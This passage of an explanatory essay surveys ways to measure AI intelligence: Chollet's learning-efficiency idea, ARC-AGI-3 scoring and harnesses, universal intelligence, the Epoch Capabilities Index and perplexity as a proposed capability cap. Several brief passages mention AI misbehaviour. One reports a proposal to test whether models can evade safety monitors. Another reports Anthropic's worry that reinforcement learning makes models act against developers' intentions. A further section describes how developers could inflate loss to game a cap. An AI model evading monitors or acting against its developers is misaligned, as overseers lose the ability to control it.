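|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 100 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Slow learner | 10,000 | 0.2 | 80 | 0.5 | 0.006 |
| Hand-written program | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A benchmark that recorded only wins would rank the fast learner, the slow learner, and the hand-written program equally. Measured by speed of learning, the fast learner is about 80 times as intelligent as the slow one, and the program scores zero because it had nothing left to learn.

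Nobody can calculate these numbers for a real system, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does a job, and nobody knows how much of a puzzle's solution is already in a language model's weights. Chollet meant the definition as a guide to designing tests, and he accepted that other definitions might be valid for other purposes. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, one speaker doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but agrees that it is one sign of intelligence. The doubt is reasonable, since an elderly judge may be slow to learn a card game and still show great intelligence in court.

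### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Chollet could not measure priors, so he tried to hold them constant. He designed his 2019 puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, to require only what psychologists call core knowledge. This near-innate knowledge includes the ideas that objects persist and that some things pursue goals, and a sense of small numbers and simple geometry. Each puzzle has its own rule and only a few examples, so neither outside knowledge nor practice on other puzzles was supposed to help much.

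The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Large language models did badly until OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with puzzles that take people about five minutes each instead of 30 seconds, according to ARC Prize's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The best contest entry that year scored 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won in December 2026 with 91.25% and that three other teams passed 85%.

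ARC Prize suspects that some of the progress on both tests came from training on similar puzzles, whether or not developers intended it. A model can invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on its successes, millions of times over. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches ARC's numbering, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The *ARC-AGI-3* report calls this strong evidence that the model had learned from ARC data.

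At the other extreme, *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small model that Vakde trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. It learned from about 1,000 puzzles and outscored many large language models, which had trained on vast amounts of text. This is close to a real version of the card-game example, since the scores don't measure how much training each system needed.

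### The design of ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It consists of 135 small games, 25 of them public. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. A model learns from the prompt only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to send its moves. The player has to experiment, work out the rules, guess the goal and then plan how to reach it. The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognizable pictures and conventions such as green meaning "go". Each game has several levels, and the first is an easy tutorial. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

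The score depends on how many actions the player takes, because each action is a small amount of experience with the game. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the rule for each completed level:

level score = (human baseline actions / AI actions)<sup>2</sup>

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline therefore scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. ARC Prize stops a run at five times the baseline, when the AI can score at most 4% for the level. The maximum score for a level is 115%, which an AI reaches by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline.

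Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. Suppose an AI matches the baseline on the first four levels of a six-level game, takes twice as many actions on the fifth and fails the sixth. Its score is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 × 0.25) / 21, or about 54%. A game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so efficiency on the early levels can't make up for failing the last one. The total score is the average across all games.

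### Where the human baseline comes from

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* covers 458 participants, all members of the public who came to a testing centre in San Francisco. They received about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. Each had one attempt at a game they had never seen. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them finished every level.

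The baseline for a level is the median number of actions taken by the players who completed it. If an even number of players completed it, the baseline is the higher of the two middle counts. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player's count, but found that one lucky early choice could set a standard that was almost impossible to match.

ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, and at least one person did solve each of them. But in the published results for the 25 public games, players finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. OpenAI estimated that the average tester would score 48% on these games. Two of the 14 people who tried the hardest game completed it, so the baseline for its last level is one person's action count. An online critic, momom2, complains that this way of choosing the baseline guarantees high human scores while penalizing any AI that falls short of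 them.

The complaint is partly right. A score of 100% means matching a typical successful player on every level of every game, which very few people could do. That is a fair target for a claim about efficient learning, but comparing a model's score with "100% for humans" exaggerates an ordinary person's lead. When GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games with OpenAI's preferred harness, it was about 62 points below 100% but about ten points below the average tester.

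### Astra's results and the effect of the harness

At launch, the best model on the private games, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. GPT-5.5, a later model, scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In September, ARC Prize reported these results for GPT-6 Astra at different reasoning settings.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapter that keeps reasoning |
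|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected action counts to still distinguish people from machines even after machines could finish the games. The score may therefore depend mostly on whether a model works out the rules at all.

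The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, not its hidden reasoning. OpenAI had reported in July that the official harness discarded a model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. Fixing both problems raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra show the same effect.

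Some harnesses do give a model skill that comes from its developers' preparation rather than its own intelligence, as Chollet described. Researchers at Duke University built one while they had access to three of the public games. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* report, it raised Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from zero to 97.1%, but on another game the model scored zero with or without it. ARC Prize therefore announced at launch that official scores would use no harness, because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence rather than that of the people who had prepared it for the test.

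This objection does not apply to the adapter, which contains no information about the games. Human players, including ARC Prize's testers, remember why they made their last move, so the 99.9% is the better comparison with people. It also describes the system that customers can use. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies under the same conditions. It also tests whether a model writes down what it will need later, which matters in any job too long for the model to keep all its reasoning.

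ARC Prize now reports both scores, and they still differ widely. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it, while Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. The gap between the two models is 2.5 points with the adapter and about 20 without it. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%.

Contest scores clearly measure the whole system. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes agents built on a model that anyone can download. They record confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files, and do not train on the test games. The system scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard while running offline on a single graphics card. Frieder attributes the score to many design and training choices rather than any one component. The result is further evidence that saved notes can serve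 some of the functions of memory.

### Why saturation is not proof of AGI

ARC Prize's definition of AGI covers every skill that people can acquire, but Astra's score comes from only 55 games, each designed for people to finish within about 20 minutes. The score is strong evidence that Astra can learn such games efficiently, but much weaker evidence about skills that take months to learn or that depend on other people's reactions.

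An action count also covers only one of Chollet's three quantities. A model trained on thousands of similar games would need fewer actions in a new one even if it had not become any better at learning. ARC Prize tries to prevent this by keeping most of the games private and making them unlike the public ones, but it cannot inspect everything a company trained on. The benchmark's rules also allow unlimited thinking between actions. Astra's best run cost about $340 per game, while human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. The *ARC-AGI-3* report calls the decision to reduce every kind of efficiency to a count of actions "opinionated".

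ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will target what the organizers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require coming up with new ideas instead of applying known ones. ARC Prize said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that beating it would not prove AGI, and its definition of AGI implies that the series should end when nobody can find a skill that people acquire more efficiently than machines. Both points weaken a possible objection that the new benchmark moves the goalposts.

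### Whether learning speed escapes the human yardstick

Chollet writes that a human frame of reference for testing intelligence "is not only legitimate, it is necessary", even though a tester could time how fast any learner learns any task. He accepts that human intelligence is specialised, but argues that every test needs some range of tasks, and that the tasks relevant to people are the only range we can assess meaningfully for now. He therefore rejects Legg and Hutter's universal measure.

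People affect ARC-AGI-3 in three places: the scoring, the choice of games and the knowledge that the games assume.

The scoring would be the easiest part to change. ARC Prize already estimates the fewest actions a player who knew the rules would need to finish a game. If that number were 40, and two systems took 60 and 100 actions, a tester could report that they spent 20 and 60 extra actions learning how the game works, without needing a human score. The present rule also hides any large advantage over people, because it caps the score for each level at 115%. An AI that used half as many actions as the human baseline would score 400% without the cap, but it receives the same 115% as one that is only slightly more efficient than people.

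Choosing games without human testers would be harder but possible. ARC Prize drops any game that fewer than two testers can finish, so a machine gets no credit for learning something that people can't. ARC Prize could keep such games if a program confirmed that they can be solved.

The assumed knowledge is the hardest to remove, because a game needs regularities for players to discover, and human designers will choose ones they can recognize. A machine that started with different assumptions might learn slowly in these games and quickly elsewhere. Chollet acknowledged that a system with less than human core knowledge would be at a disadvantage. He also wrote that testers should not use such a test on systems with more built-in knowledge than it assumes, a rule that seems to exclude every large language model. ARC Prize instead designs games in which the extra knowledge should not help. The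 adults who take the test also have extra knowledge, often including years of experience with video games.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues keep Chollet's emphasis on learning but drop the human limit. They call their goal superhuman adaptable intelligence and would measure it by speed of learning. Such a system could learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and also learn useful tasks that people cannot. In their view, human baselines may help early on but have little to do with reaching superhuman ability.

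The first half of this definition still requires a human baseline, because showing that a system exceeds people at a task requires measuring people. But the definition no longer limits credit to human abilities, so a machine that learned echolocation, which earned nothing on the AGI Score, would now get credit for it.

To measure how quickly a system learns, a tester must first decide what level of skill it has to reach. Suppose one system locates objects by their echoes with 80% accuracy after ten examples but never gets past 85%. Another needs 100 examples to reach 80%, but reaches 99% after 1,000. The first learns faster if the target is 80%, and the second if it is 90%. Human performance is a natural target for tasks that people do. For other tasks, the tester needs a different target, such as the accuracy a robot needs to cross a room safely.

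The tester must also choose whether to count time or computation. A system that learns in an hour on 10,000 chips is faster than one that takes a day on a single chip, but uses over 400 times as much computation. A system that already has the skill needs no time to acquire it, so it gets the best possible score on a simple measure of speed but no credit under Chollet's formula. The simple measure may suit Goldfeder and colleagues, who want useful systems and recommend giving them a lot of general knowledge in advance. But comparing systems' ability to learn would require tasks that are new to all of them.

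A single score would also require a list of useful tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues mention economic value and social agreement as possible ways to define usefulness, but leave the choice to others. Chollet's formula has the same gap, since somebody has to supply the value *ω* for each task.

Their enthusiasm for specialised systems also makes it unclear whose learning to time. They write that the AI that folds our proteins should not be the one that folds our laundry, and give AlphaFold as an example of what specialisation can achieve. But researchers at Google DeepMind chose the problem of protein folding and designed AlphaFold to solve it, so the system did not adapt itself to the task. Timing only the training leaves out the researchers' work, while timing from when they took up the problem partly measures their own intelligence, by Chollet's reasoning.

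## Measures that need no human reference

AlphaFold also shows where comparison with humans stops working as a measure. Morris and colleagues gave it their top rating, Superhuman, and a successor with half as many errors would get the same rating. Biologists could still tell the two programs apart by comparing their predicted protein shapes with laboratory measurements.

The problem is worse when no person has done the task. The AGI Society recounts that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed an AI system's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which no person had solved. A tester couldn't express a correct proof as a percentage of human performance, because that would mean dividing by the number of people who had solved the problem, which was zero. Calling such a proof superhuman would be accurate but wouldn't show how far it exceeded human ability. The label would apply equally whether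 mathematicians would otherwise have found a proof within a year or never.

If two chess programs beat Magnus Carlsen in every game, their results against him can't show which is better, so programmers make them play each other. The Elo rating system converts the results into points, and a player with a 400-point lead is expected to score about 91% of the available points in their games. The scale has no upper limit, and it kept working after people could no longer compete with programs. But chess ratings cover only one game, and a measure of general intelligence needs to cover much more.

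### Universal intelligence

In 2007 Legg and Hutter proposed using every environment that a computer could simulate. They defined an agent's universal intelligence, written with the Greek letter upsilon, as

Υ(*π*) = Σ<sub>*μ*</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> · *V*(*π*, *μ*)

- *π* is the agent, described only by how it acts after each possible history of events.
- *μ* is an environment. It receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards, so it could be a maze, a card game or a simulated shop.
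- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
- 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of complexity.

The sum runs over all the environments. There are infinitely many, so giving them all the same weight would make the total infinite. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight, in the spirit of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits is the best one to try first. The weights add up to no more than 1, so no agent can score above 1.

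The formula doesn't refer to people. Deep Blue would score close to zero, because it succeeds in just one fairly complex environment. Planning also raises an agent's score, since *V* includes reward from the whole interaction and some environments reward an early sacrifice much later.

Suppose there are only three environments, A, B and C, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits and weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. A specialist succeeds completely in A and fails in the others, and an all-rounder gets half the possible reward in each. The last column reverses the complexities, so that A has 5 bits and C has 2.

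| Agent | Success in A, B and C | Υ with A simplest | Υ with C simplest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.031 |
| All-rounder | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.203 | 0.203 |

When A is simplest, the specialist wins because A alone carries 62% of the total weight. This is an odd result for a measure of generality. When C is simplest, the specialist's score falls by seven-eighths, although its behavior hasn't changed.

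### The choice of reference machine

A change of programming language could cause this reversal. The length of a program depends on the language, or, in the theory's terms, on the reference machine that runs it. A chess program takes many lines of code in most languages, but it would be very short in a language with a single command for "play chess".

The standard mathematical answer to this worry is that any general-purpose language can imitate any other with a translator of fixed length, so an object's complexity in the two languages differs by at most that length. This difference hardly matters for a very long object, but it matters a great deal in Legg and Hutter's formula, where each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. A translator of 100 bits could change that weight by a factor of 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>.

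Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 how severe this problem can be. Hutter had earlier described AIXI, an ideal agent that earns the highest possible score on a given reference machine, though no computer could run it. Leike and Hutter constructed reference machines that favour environments in which any departure from a chosen behaviour, such as doing nothing, brings zero reward forever. An AIXI based on such a machine never risks acting, so it never finds out that acting would not end its rewards. They also proved that for any agent a computer can run, some reference machine gives it a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. They concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

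Nobody would pick one of those machines by accident, and a tester could reasonably insist on an ordinary language with no peculiar commands. But ordinary languages can differ by far more than the three bits that changed the ranking in the example with three environments. Universal intelligence therefore still depends on a human choice, though the tester chooses a language instead of a list of tasks, and the effects of that choice are harder to see.

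Majumdar presents a dilemma for any definition of AGI as universal problem solving. If the range of problems is unlimited, it includes some that no program can solve, and if someone restricts the range, their choice of restriction determines what counts as AGI. Legg and Hutter avoid the first problem because they average an agent's rewards instead of requiring it to succeed everywhere. They still face the second, because an agent's score depends on the weights they choose for that average.

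Goldfeder and colleagues reject the definition as "not feasible", since no system with finite resources could be strong in so many environments. This objection is weaker, because universal intelligence is a scale with no pass mark, and it can rank an agent that scores far below 1.

### Making the measure usable

Even a tester who has settled on a language cannot calculate *K*. Suppose a program could calculate the complexity of any string. A second program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. This second program might be only a few thousand bits long. But since it prints the string, the string's complexity is at most a few thousand bits, which contradicts the calculation that it exceeds a million. The same argument applies to environments. A tester who finds a program for an environment knows that the environment's complexity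 is no greater than the program's length, but in general can't rule out a shorter program.

In 2011, Legg and Joel Veness found a way to avoid calculating *K*. If a tester writes programs by tossing a coin for each bit, the probability of getting any particular ten-bit program is 2<sup>−10</sup>, which is the weight that program should have. The tester can then run an agent in a large sample of these random environments and average its rewards. Legg and Veness tried this with a few simple agents and got roughly the ranking they expected. But many random programs do nothing interesting, so most of the test is of little use for measuring an agent as capable as a person.

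José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe had published a more practical design in 2010, the anytime intelligence test. The AGI Society includes it among proposed tests of general intelligence and notes that it can accommodate agents of different levels and speeds. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe made several changes to Legg and Hutter's measure:

- They replaced *K* with a version of complexity that also counts running time. A 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps gets 20 + log<sub>2</sub> 1,024, or 30. Testers can calculate this, because very slow programs stop being candidates for the shortest.
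- They kept only environments in which the agent's actions continue to affect its rewards, and balanced the rewards so that random behaviour scores zero on average.
- The test starts with simple environments and short time limits. It gets harder when the agent does well and easier when it does badly.

A tester can stop at any moment and read off an estimate, which gets more accurate the longer the test runs.

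In 2011 Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, including both of the test's designers, gave a simplified version of the test to 20 people and to Q-learning, a basic algorithm that learns by trial and error. The algorithm did about as well as the people. Hardly anyone believes that Q-learning is as intelligent as a person, so this version of the test evidently missed something important. People may be good at environments that contain objects and other people, and randomly generated environments rarely contain either.

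But that conclusion uses people as a reference. A researcher who applied the definition literally would have to accept the result as a surprising fact about Q-learning. Testers need some reason to trust a test with no human standard when it gives strange results, and so far the best reason has been that it ranks familiar minds in a sensible order.

### Scales estimated from test results

A more modest approach keeps existing benchmarks and drops the human baseline. Epoch AI does this in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* on the same scale. It assumes that

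score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*α*(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

where *α* sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The formula has the same shape as METR's curve for time horizons, but the difficulty comes from how models score and not from how long people take. Software then looks for the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best reproduce all the known scores.

The next table shows what the formula predicts for three imaginary models on two benchmarks when *α* is 0.1.

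| Capability | Score when difficulty is 120 | Score when difficulty is 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 73% | 12% |
| 150 | 95% | 50% |
| 170 | 99% | 88% |

The top two models score almost the same on the easier benchmark but 38 points apart on the harder one. Two models can also share a scale without having taken any of the same tests, as long as enough other models' scores link the benchmarks. Epoch AI can therefore compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even though the older model's benchmarks are now saturated.

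Although the scale has no upper limit, every benchmark has a maximum score. By the same formula, a model at 190 would score 98% on the harder test and a model at 210 would score almost 100%. A few flawed questions could hide that difference, so people have to keep writing harder questions.

The scale has no natural zero, so Epoch AI fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These scores look like IQs but are unrelated to them. Equal gaps in score multiply the odds of success on any one benchmark by the same factor. With an *α* of 0.1, for example, 20 points multiply the odds by about seven. Lewis's objection to METR's chart applies here too, because equal changes in the odds are not necessarily equal changes in capability. He adds that tests of people have a similar problem. Anyone who uses the index to decide whether progress is accelerating has to assume that Lewis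 is wrong, or at least that the distortion is small.

The index still depends on human judgment through the choice of benchmarks. It can include only tests that people have built and run on many models, and these tend to cover verifiable tasks such as mathematics and coding. It also reduces each model to one number, so a model that is excellent at law and poor at programming gets a middling score that doesn't predict its performance in either field. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on the index but differed widely on Epoch AI's own work.

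In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Lexin Zhou and colleagues measure each ability separately. They wrote 18 rubrics that rate a question's demand for attention, logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences and other abilities, from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. They used GPT-4o to apply the rubrics to about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks. A model's ability on each scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

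These ratings can predict whether a given model will answer a new question correctly, which a single index cannot do. They also make it easier to see what a benchmark tests. Zhou and colleagues found, for instance, that civil-service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also required a lot of specialist knowledge. Nobody has to take the test to provide a baseline, but people chose the 18 demands to rate, described each level, and devoted none of the scales to planning.

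### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, and it needs no exam questions. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. If it gave the three tokens that actually came next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their combined probability is 1/64. The cube root of 64 is 4, so the perplexity is 4, which means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

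Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of this number, which is about 1.39 in the example, and call it log-perplexity or loss. Pretraining loss is the loss of a model that has learned to predict a huge amount of text (the stage called pretraining) but has not yet had reinforcement learning.

On November 22, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use this number to compare their models and set shared safety standards. In his view, most other techniques only harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. He published OpenAI's figures even though they would help competitors. Cotra and Denain (2026) explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the figures cover 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI code, which the company had kept out of their training.

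GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The drop from 0.91 to 0.76 is per token, so over 1,000 tokens it makes the correct text e<sup>150</sup>, or about 10<sup>65</sup>, times as probable.

Cotra and Denain found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken a developer almost three years at the old rate and would take less than five months at the new one.

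### OpenAI's proposal to limit capability

On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as the shared measure and called it OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". They did not say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it.

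Perplexity is an awkward measure for a limit defined relative to people, because no point on its scale corresponds to human ability. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people predict the next token worse than even small language models of the time. By this measure, machines passed the human level years before they could reliably do arithmetic. Someone would have to work out separately which perplexity values correspond to which dangers. OpenAI sensibly suggests in its post that the first threshold be based on whether people can still monitor what models do, but perplexity does not measure that.

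On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He thought loss made a poor limit, partly because it misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) gives the figures. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

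| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

Capability rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 with almost no change in loss. That rise is larger than the 20-point gap between the two models Epoch AI used to fix its scale. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

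Kaplan concludes that loss tends to indicate the least a model can do, not the most. This is a serious problem for a safety limit, which is meant to keep models from doing too much, because a high loss would not show that a model was safe.

Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in pretraining loss although OpenAI released them almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training. The evidence is strong for that period, but pretraining has improved quickly since, and loss may now follow capability more closely. Kaplan's examples are also most effective against a limit based on loss alone, while Pachocki had proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements".

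Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to estimate how much a cap on perplexity would slow AI progress. He compared open-weight reasoning models. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52% as fast as they did among the best open-weight reasoning models overall. If the same were true of the leading companies' models, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. He is unsure that it would be, because companies under a cap would put more effort into the methods they could still use.

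Kaplan also objects that a cap would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to make a model act against its developers' intentions. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

### How a company could game the number

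Kaplan also warns that a company could easily make its loss look worse. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never uses the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any test that contains a Z, because it gives zero probability to every token with that letter.

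An auditor would notice that trick, but milder ones would be harder to spot. Suppose a developer takes a group of tokens that makes up 1% of the text and divides their probabilities by 10,000. The natural logarithm of 10,000 is about 9.2, so the log-perplexity rises by about 0.092. A model that should score 0.76 would score 0.85, more than halfway back to GPT-4's score, and its users might hardly notice the change.

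Honest developers can also report misleading numbers. Suppose two models each give a passage a probability of 2<sup>−100</sup>, but the first divides it into 50 tokens and the second into 25. They predict the passage equally well, yet the first has a perplexity of 4 and the second has a perplexity of 16. *Perplexity of a probability distribution* therefore warns against comparing models with different vocabularies. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may have distorted its own curve. Dividing the loss by the number of characters would correct for this. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared set of test passages.

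They also worry that while a cap was in place, companies would keep finding better training methods that they weren't allowed to use at full scale. Progress could then be very fast once the cap was lifted or someone broke it. They support the proposal anyway, because it would gain time and give companies a standard to improve on.

Kaplan instead proposes scoring the finished model's capability with a measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, testing directly whether the model can evade safety monitors, and measuring how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent auditors inside the companies would check the results. Lorica (2026) similarly argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that monitoring and AI's share of research deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance. Kaplan's measures would describe a finished system much better than loss does.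 But a capability index depends on benchmarks that people chose, so his proposal gives up most of what made perplexity attractive as a measure without exams.

### What a good predictor can get wrong

Even without cheating or reinforcement learning, perplexity can rank a model whose first choice is always wrong above one whose first choice is always right. Suppose one model always gives the correct token a probability of 40% and two wrong ones 30% each. Its perplexity is 2.5. Another model always gives the correct token 49% and a single wrong one 51%. Its perplexity is lower, and therefore better, at about 2.04. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) analyses this kind of case. It also proves that if a compact version of the design behind most language models predicts any sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence that it gets wrong with a very low perplexity.

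The average also hides rare mistakes, which matter especially in long plans. If a model assigns a probability of 100% to 999 correct tokens and 1% to the remaining one, its perplexity over the whole passage is only 1.005. If that one token sets the size of a shop's June order for cold drinks, a mistake could put the shop out of business by the end of July.

Perplexity still depends on people, who choose the text and write much of it. A low perplexity therefore partly reflects familiarity with what people write and how they write it. OpenAI's sample consists of its own code, which may favour models that are good at programming. Perplexity can also fall only so far, because some of what people write is unpredictable even to an ideal reader. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows what this limit is, so a model could be close to it without anyone realizing.

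### Six measures compared

The entries under learning efficiency distinguish Chollet's formula from ARC-AGI-3, which is the closest thing to a working version of it.

| Measure | What it rewards | Where people enter | Can testers compute it? | Does it have a ceiling? | Does it detect long-horizon planning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert exams | Correct answers to hard questions | They write the questions and the answer key | Yes | Yes, full marks | Hardly at all |
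| Ability profile | Competence across human abilities | They choose the abilities, pass marks and any weights | Yes, with some marking by hand | Yes, 100% on the AGI Score | Slightly, with one point in 100 on the AGI Score |
| Time horizon | Finishing tasks that take people a long time | Their working time is the unit, and they choose the tasks | Yes, but only roughly for the longest tasks | No, but testers run out of long tasks | Partly, mixed with knowledge and reliability |
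| Learning efficiency | Mastering new tasks with little practice | They choose the tasks and, in ARC-AGI-3, set the baseline | The formula no, ARC-AGI-3 yes | The formula has no human ceiling, ARC-AGI-3 has a maximum score | Only within short games |
| Universal intelligence | Reward across all computable environments, especially simple ones | They choose the reference machine | No, only approximations | Yes, but not one set by human ability | Yes in principle |
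| Perplexity | Predicting text | They choose the text and write much of it | Yes, with access to the model's probabilities | Yes, at an unknown level | Hardly at all |
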